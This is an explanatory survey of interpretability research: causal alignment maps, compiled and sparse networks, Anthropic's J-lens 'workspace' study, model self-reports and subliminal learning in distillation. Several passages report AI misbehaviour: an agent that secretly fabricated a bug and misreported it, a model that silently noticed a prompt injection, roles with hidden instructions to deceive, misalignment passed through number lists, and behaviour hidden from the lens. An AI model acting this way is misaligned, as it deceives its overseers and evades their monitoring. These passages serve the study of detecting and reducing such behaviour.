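In a distributed representation, the carry may be spread across several units. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which uses a conversion called an alignment map to put the activations into new coordinates, swaps one coordinate, and converts the result back.

Suppose two units encode the carry in the sum of their activations, which is 4 when there is a carry and 2 when there isn't, and encode some other information in the difference. In the base run, 17 + 25, the activations are 3 and 1, with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. In the source run, 31 + 46, they are 0 and 2, with a sum of 2 and a difference of −2. To swap only the carry, we take the sum from the source and keep the difference from the base, so the activations become 2 and 0. Neither unit had its new value in either run, so copying one unit at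 a time could not have produced this state.

Nobody knows the right map in advance, so the researchers train it. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the map to reduce

−log *P*(algorithm's answer | base problem, swapped state)

on average over many pairs. They then measure its accuracy on new pairs. The weakness of this method is that the map learns to make the test succeed, and a flexible enough map might succeed whatever the network does.

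### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers can check their methods on networks whose procedures they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does the reverse of extracting a program from a trained network: it turns a readable program into transformer weights, without any training.

The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match the operations of a transformer. Each variable in RASP has one value for every position in the text. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP layer does. For each position, a select operation chooses which positions to draw on, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Together, these two operations do what an attention head does.

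One of Lindner and colleagues' example programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the text "xacx", an elementwise operation first marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the program then selects all the positions up to and including that one and averages their marks, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Another program sorts numbers by counting, for each number, how many of the others are smaller. For 7, 2 and 5 the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the 2 goes first, the 5 second and the 7 last.

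Tracr represents the program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It turns elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select and aggregate operations into attention heads, then arranges these in layers and writes the weights. Each variable has its own reserved part of the internal state. The program for counting x's needs 14 numbers at each position: twelve for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction. The compiled network is a white box, since anyone can point to the number that holds the fraction.

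Automatic methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a task, have done well on compiled networks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that its method, ACDC, perfectly recovered two compiled circuits, with 10 and 15 connections. Even for circuits this small, the right answer depends on how researchers test whether a connection matters. They replace the value it carries, either with zero or with its value from another input. If a connection always carries a 1, replacing that value with zero may break the network, while replacing it with the 1 from another input changes nothing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that three discovery methods recovered the compiled circuits perfectly when they used the same kind of replacement as the definition of the true circuit, but could miss part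 of a circuit when they used a different kind.

Success on compiled networks also may not carry over to trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) notes that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that it uses only a small part of its internal state. Compiled networks also lack superposition, meaning that they never pack more features into their state than it has dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing their internal states into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped features they didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition.

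*InterpBench* instead trains a transformer to implement the same circuit as a known program, so its weights are more like those of ordinary trained networks. This is hard to do. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to this benchmark. For 21 of them, the trained network did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and another took too long to compile, which left eight.

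### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these tests can single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the parity of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to do this is to check whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if only the first check is true. Another is to check whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check is true. When both bits are 1, both methods answer 0, but the checks are both true in the first method and both false in the second.

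The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that passed the swapping test every time. They found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto groups of units, with at least one for each algorithm. So even perfect accuracy on the swapping test (interchange intervention accuracy) did not show which of the two algorithms the network used.

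As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow these to one.

Two bits have only four combinations, though, so an explanation of this network has to fit only four cases. An explanation of two-digit addition would have to fit 8,100 pairs of numbers. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical operations at once, but the number no longer clearly fell beyond four operations.

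Studies of language models disagree about how much differences between circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found different circuits that were interchangeable, so the differences might not matter much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits were not interchangeable when they came from different but defensible choices of analysis. The results may differ because the first study varied the inputs and the second varied the method. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

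One response is to make more modest claims. The claim that some group of at most three heads carries the answer can be true even if several groups do. He, Wu and colleagues worked out how much evidence such a claim needs. If *α* is the acceptable chance of error, an experiment needs on average at least

ln(1/*α*)/*D*

trials, where *D* measures how much each trial helps to distinguish the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With *α* = 0.05 and *D* = 0.1, that is 30 trials. If *D* is zero, as it was when they could observe only the inputs and outputs of the looped network, no number is enough. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they established 220 of the 223 claims about circuits that they tested.

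### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues assigned groups of units to each variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the alignment map be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that, under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then pass the swapping test on any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some internal state that leads to it.

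If the map between the network's states and the algorithm's values is complicated enough, a network can pass the test for an algorithm it has never used. For example, the network's state for 17 + 25 differs from its state for every other problem, so the map can recognise the problem and work out the carry itself. When we replace that carry with 0, the map can convert the result into a state from which the network outputs 32. The network then passes the test, even though the map has done the addition.

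With flexible maps, even networks that cannot do the task can pass the swapping test. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, with an algorithm that checks the order of the names. Untrained language models with random weights scored 100 per cent with flexible maps. As a model with 410 million parameters learned the task, a flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before the model could do it. The scores of linear maps, which use only weighted sums of the activations, rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

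Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs can expose this kind of success. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map did badly. For two-digit addition, researchers could train the map on some combinations of digits and test it on the rest. The test can still miss such a success, because the flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names.

Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. Small recurrent networks do have such variables, though, and a test restricted to linear maps would miss them.

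*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose the added unit that records gender and affects nothing has activation *p*, and another activation, *q*, makes the model write "are" when it is positive and "is" when it is negative. In "The man next to the counter", *p* is −1 and *q* is −0.5. In "The woman next to the counter", *p* is 1 but *q* is still −0.5, so the model writes "is" after both.

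Suppose that the map uses the sum *p* + *q* and the difference *p* − *q*. For the man, the sum is −1.5 and the difference is −0.5. For the woman, the sum is 0.5. If we put her sum into his sentence and keep his difference, *p* becomes 0 and *q* becomes 0.5, and the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if the model chooses the verb by gender, but the map has turned a difference in *p* into a change in *q*. Changing *p* alone would reveal the mistake, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which directions to separate. The researchers found such false features in real models, both for grammar and for two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

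Makelov and colleagues had already described a related illusion in 2024, in which a swap works through a normally inactive pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway is not necessarily a problem and the resulting explanation could still help people predict and control the network.

### Does there have to be one right description?

Whether several explanations are a problem depends partly on what people want from them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that it is a mistake to look for a single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists describe the same organism at several levels, and different descriptions of a network may help researchers control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Describing addition as columns and carries is compatible with describing the attention heads involved, just as describing a pupil's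 longhand is compatible with describing her brain cells.

That doesn't explain away Méloux and colleagues' result, because they counted only explanations that contradict each other despite having the same purpose and level of detail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that anyone who believes a network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. It gives an example of two explanations that are mirror images of each other and equally simple, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose either one.

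Some researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, judge explanations by whether they help with practical tasks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) replies that success on a practical test supports a broader conclusion only if we can rule out other explanations that would also pass the test but fail later. For example, any swap that reliably changes a network's answer to 17 + 25 is enough if we only want to change that answer, but to predict whether the network will carry correctly in sums unlike those it has seen, we need to know whether it really uses a carry.

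### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

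The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance, so the model relied on that circuit.

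One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit had nine connections. One unit detected an opening quotation mark and another registered whether it was single or double. An attention head then used the first unit to find the mark and copied its type from the second.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. With two opening brackets, the average is 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. This is stronger evidence than a good score on familiar examples, because the explanation predicted a mistake nobody had been looking for.

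Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits because they looked simple and analysed them by hand, which took about a day each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

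Later work has examined individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, unlike those in dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the limit on size remains.

Understanding a readable model also doesn't explain how the dense models people use work, since they might do the same task differently. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers called bridges that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code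 should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

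## What can a network report about its own skills?

Asking a language model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its circuits, but its explanation may be false. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the researchers had traced the model's circuits during such sums and found that it uses a different method.

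One part of the model works with approximate values, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another part uses only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two parts together give 95. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 into the tens column, because the rough sum already covers the tens.

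To find these paths, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using many units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something people can name. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. To label the features, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of points.

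They also tested the paths by suppressing features. Without the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. So the two paths explain much of what the model does, but not all of it.

Studies of other models describe addition differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, shaped like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add using a version of the clock method. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models anticipate carries by looking only one digit ahead. This usually works for two numbers but can fail. In 445 + 355, the tens digits add up to 9, so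 a model has to look at the units to know that the answer starts with 8. Looking ahead for a carry is closer to what Claude claimed to do, so Claude's explanation might be less wrong for some models than for others.

Claude's explanation was wrong because Claude had learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to explain by predicting text in which people explain their sums, and people usually say that they carried the 1. It learned to add through changes to its weights that made right answers more likely. Ordinary training doesn't check whether the explanation matches the method Claude uses. An adult who recites her school method may also be wrong about how she adds now, but she is describing a method she once used.

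### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's internal activity that its reports draw on (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, its state, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix *W* turns the state into a score for each token. To find out what a state in a middle layer might lead the model to write, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to each number in that state would change each number in the final state, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over many positions and 1,000 sample texts:

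*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*_final,t′ is the final state at position *t*′. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian matrix, so the researchers named their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. To read a state *h* at layer ℓ, they compute

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J*_ℓ*h*))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

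For example, take a state of only two numbers, 2 and 1, and a vocabulary of two words. Suppose that *J* turns the state into

- 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 1
- 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4

and that *W* uses the first result as the score for "chair" and the second as the score for "spider". If we skip the rescaling, softmax gives "spider" a probability of 95 per cent. The model may not be about to write "spider", but a state like this tends, on average, to make it write the word at some point.

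A state can favour a word for reasons that apply only to one text. Averaging over many texts instead picks out content that the model could put into words in general. Unlike a linear probe, the lens can also show concepts that researchers did not choose in advance.

Each token has its own J-lens vector, the weights that turn a state into that token's score. In the example, the vector for "spider" is (1, 2). Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the states that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. They can split any state into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. It contains meaningful words only from about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly holds the next token.

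### Do reports match the J-space?

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the amounts of the Soccer and Rugby vectors in the model's state and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

Some agreement was inevitable, since the lens is built from effects on the model's output. A better test is whether the rest of the state could have produced the same report. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's state just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about soccer", and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in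 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size. When they also stopped the remainder from altering the J-space in later layers, swapping it had no effect.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report anything it detected. While the model was reading the question, they added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to its activations. The model named the planted word in most trials. These reports are easier to check than the model's explanation of how it does addition, because the researchers know what they planted.

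The result is weaker evidence that the model can tell whether anyone has planted a thought. When the researchers planted nothing but began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected something, its most likely answer was "elephant". That word already ranked near the top in the lens while the model read the question, so the answer matched the J-space even though the claim of a planted thought was false.

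A model also does not always report what its J-space contains. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then began its answer for it with the option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, but the model still argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" (short for prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads), but the model's reply did not mention the results.

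### Silent steps

The J-space also contains some intermediate results that the model uses but doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that each needed one unstated fact, and the swap produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

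If the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", the swap could have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate fact took effect earlier in the layers, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model used the fact to work out the answer. The researchers had also fixed the J-lens vectors before running these tests, which makes the swaps less open to the objection that Sutter and colleagues raised against flexible alignment maps.

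The lens can show several steps of arithmetic in order. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the lens first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and finally 49. The researchers confirmed that these values mattered at the depths where the lens showed them by replacing parts of the model's state. Merin found hardly any sign of such steps when other models answered two-step sums directly, so this may vary between models.

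Sonnet 4.5 could calculate while writing about something else. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the text.

Different calculations can use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space and asked the model about the country's capital, language and continent. Its answers changed to those for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model either calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't match the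 vectors for number words.

### What works without the J-space

Skills that don't involve reports or silent steps may work without the J-space. To test this, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it. The results were similar across eight passages, although the name of the passage's language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task.

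Another test used text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue it, a model must track how many characters it has written and start a new line at the right point. Sonnet 4.5 did this without any numbers appearing in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

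So the model can sometimes report information that it normally uses without the J-space. But it reported only the count, not how it had counted, like the typists who knew which word they were typing but not which hand typed each letter. Similarly, a model may be able to report that 36 + 59 is 95 but have no access to the two paths that produced the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for words that the model was likely to write next. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that needed an unstated fact fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Ordinary text prediction changed much less.

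They also tested 14 kinds of task. Even the heaviest suppression hardly affected Sonnet 4.5's performance on multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, judging whether a review was positive or spotting the odd one out. The model did considerably worse at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and decoding simple ciphers, and fell well below the normal level of Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school word problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

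The experiment removed ten J-space vectors at a time, while the researchers estimate that about 25 are typically active. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), nevertheless describes this as deleting the J-space entirely. It also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, although the effect on recall depended on the type of question. The model could still choose the right answer from a list, but it did much worse on trivia questions where it had to produce the answer itself.

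### What a list of words leaves out

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Some concepts may have no token or may be spread over many. This could explain some of the failed swaps, because a swap rarely works if the original word was only weakly active. Some lists make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know whether these contain noise or something they have failed to recognise.

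The lens also doesn't show how the concepts are related. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" fits the statement that spiders have eight legs, but doesn't contain it. This seriously limits the lens's usefulness for recovering a procedure. In the sum that gave 49, the order of the layers suggested what the model did first, but the operations were already visible in the question. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 alone don't show that the model added 17 to 4 and then doubled the result. They also don't show whether it added by carrying or by combining a rough size with a last digit.

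Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. They cannot predict whether a new task will use the J-space, or explain how content gets into it. They found little in the first third of the layers, but the lens may be unable to read those layers. They also warn that a model might practise a harmful behaviour until it no longer involves the J-space, so an empty list does not show that the model is harmless.

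### How similar is this to people?

The researchers took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most brain processes run separately and unconsciously, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where other processes can use it and people can report it. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they called the finding a landmark. They had discussed drafts with the researchers, and some of the experiments grew out of their suggestions. Gurnee and colleagues compare only what brains and models do and take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

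Dehaene and Naccache point to similarities including reportability, limited capacity and use by many other processes. One difference is that people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory, while the J-space has about 25 active vectors. But many of those vectors describe the same thing. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

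The theory predicts that information enters the brain's global workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way. Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing for this, and the researchers later gave the model a mixture of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while the middle layers switched sharply to one country or the other. Another difference is that brain activity can keep circulating without new input, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers only once for each token.

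People can describe slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well, but they often invent explanations for other mental processes. In choice-blindness experiments, for example, people may fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space may have similar limits, and cite Claude's mistaken account of how it does addition, but they say the evidence is not yet sufficient.

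They distinguish between making information available to the rest of a system and monitoring the system itself. A good account of one's own skills seems to need both, but the evidence for monitoring is thinner. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" in 82 per cent. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. These words may mean that the model detects its lapse, but Gurnee and colleagues have not ruled out that the instruction itself triggers them. Dehaene and Naccache suggest testing whether the J-space also contains information about the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

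### Training models to describe themselves

Language models can sometimes describe their own habits without being told about them. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky options, without describing the habit. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. The researchers could check these answers against the trained habit and the models' choices. This tests whether a model can report what it tends to do, not how it does it. The equivalent for arithmetic would be a model reporting that it is good at addition, without explaining how it adds.

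*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) took a more direct approach by training models to describe what their internal features represent, how replacing an activation would change an answer, and which parts of the input influenced it. Researchers checked these descriptions against results from other interpretability methods and experiments on the models. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds. They generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings and can use it. But if an interpretability method mislabels a feature, a model trained on its results can learn to repeat the mistake.

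Gurnee and colleagues warn of a related problem with methods that describe activations in free text. These methods can express relationships that the J-lens misses, but their descriptions may also include content that the activations don't contain.

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say about its conduct and measured whether its conduct changed. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained it to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles, but did not train it on how to continue the task.

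In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one test, it was given transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one, and it had to write a progress report. Another model graded the reports from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 afterwards. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had also become more active in the J-space. Removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, which used roles with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 vectors raised it to 0.23.

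These tests checked the model's behaviour and the contents of its J-space, but not whether its reflections accurately described how it worked. The same approach might make a model more likely to carry the 1 when adding by teaching it to say that it does.

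## What does a student network learn from a teacher's outputs?

A student network can learn a skill by training on a teacher network's outputs, even if the teacher can't describe the skill. The student doesn't always copy obvious features of those outputs, and it sometimes learns things that nobody can see in them.

In their 2015 paper on distillation, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested how much a student network can learn from a teacher's probabilities, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images, while a smaller one trained only on the right answers made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities for all ten digits, it made 74 errors.

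They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test, so it recognised most examples of a digit it had never seen. It mainly erred by scoring 3 too low for every image. When the researchers raised the constant that the network adds to its score for 3, the errors fell to 109, with only 14 on threes, so the student got 98.6 per cent of threes right.

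The student learned about threes from the probability of a 3 that the teacher gave to images of other digits. The teacher might give one untidy 8 a 2 per cent chance of being a 3 and a neater 8 almost none. From many such comparisons, the student learned which strokes make a digit look like a 3, which the label "8" alone could not show. But the final correction did use real threes, because the researchers chose the new constant by checking results on the test images.

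### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

A student can be as accurate as its teacher and still have low fidelity, meaning that its predictions often differ from the teacher's. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to copy teachers, including teachers with the same architecture, which the students could have copied perfectly. The students still disagreed with their teachers surprisingly often, even when they were more accurate than the teachers.

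Training on more images made students match their teachers more closely but did not always make them more accurate. Stanton and colleagues attributed much of the remaining mismatch to optimisation, because students did not fully match their teachers even on the images they had trained on. A student that started near the teacher's final weights could match it closely, but one that started further away converged to a different solution.

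In *On Student-Teacher Deviations in Distillation*, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) found that students exaggerate their teachers' confidence. In simple models, they traced this to gradient descent's tendency to learn the strongest patterns in the data first, which distillation strengthens. A student that neglects the weaker patterns copies its teacher less exactly, but it may also ignore some of the noise, which would explain how it can outperform its teacher. So a student that multiplies as accurately as its teacher may still make different mistakes, and those mistakes would be poor evidence of the teacher's method.

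### Numbers from a model that loves owls

The student in the missing-digit experiment was trained on data about digits, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only replies made up entirely of numbers in the right format, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy never saw the instruction about owls. When they asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, it chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training.

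Harmful traits also passed through numbers. A teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote number lists, from which the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for control students. Putting the number lists in a model's prompt did not transfer a trait, which suggests that the lists contain no message a model can read and that the effect depends on changing the weights.

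The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student were different models, so Cloud and colleagues suspected that the two had to start from the same weights. They found the same effect in a digit classifier with thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times. On average, their students classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

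### Why a shared start helps

Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights slightly, by *d*, a list with one number per weight. For a given input, the Jacobian *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*.

If the student's loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, its first training step is

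step = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* sets the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by *d*:

*d*ᵀ(*η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η* (*Jd*)ᵀ(*Jd*) = *η* |*Jd*|²

A square is never negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher overall, whatever input it trains on. If the teacher took a step to reduce some loss, such as its errors on digits, the student's first step can't increase that loss, as long as both steps are small enough.

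In a network with two weights and one output, where *J* = (1, 2), a teacher whose weights have moved by *d* = (0.3, −0.1) has changed its output by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The student's step is proportional to 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2), and the dot product of (0.1, 0.2) with *d* is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is 0.1². The result guarantees agreement only in the overall direction. Here the teacher lowered the second weight but the student raises it, so a trait that depended only on that weight would move the wrong way.

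If *Jd* is zero, the student learns nothing, and if it is tiny, the student may learn too little to notice. The proof also covers only one small step, whereas real students take thousands, and the Jacobian changes during training. It doesn't cover students that start from different weights. Their outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides *d*, so their first step could move them toward the teacher or away from it. A shared start is therefore enough for the result, but the proof does not show that transfer requires one.

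*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works out the same argument for the digit classifier, where one set of hidden layers feeds the ten digit outputs and the three meaningless ones. Matching the meaningless outputs changes the hidden layers, which changes the digit outputs. If the student and teacher start with the same weights, the change again points towards the right answer or has no effect. Random noise works better than real images, and the analysis suggests this is because noise stimulates the hidden layers in more varied ways. It also suggests that more meaningless outputs should help, because three can pass on only a few directions of change for each image. The paper describes the alignment as guaranteed, but the exact guarantee holds only for a single step, because over many steps the weights drift and other training examples interfere.

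At each step of a full training run, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of change that would best help the student match the meaningless outputs with the one that would best improve its digit classification. The two pointed partly the same way on 78 per cent of steps, but the overlap was slight. On average they were about 89.6 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. When the researchers removed the shared part from each step, accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent. The student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well, so checking only how well it copied would not have revealed the difference.

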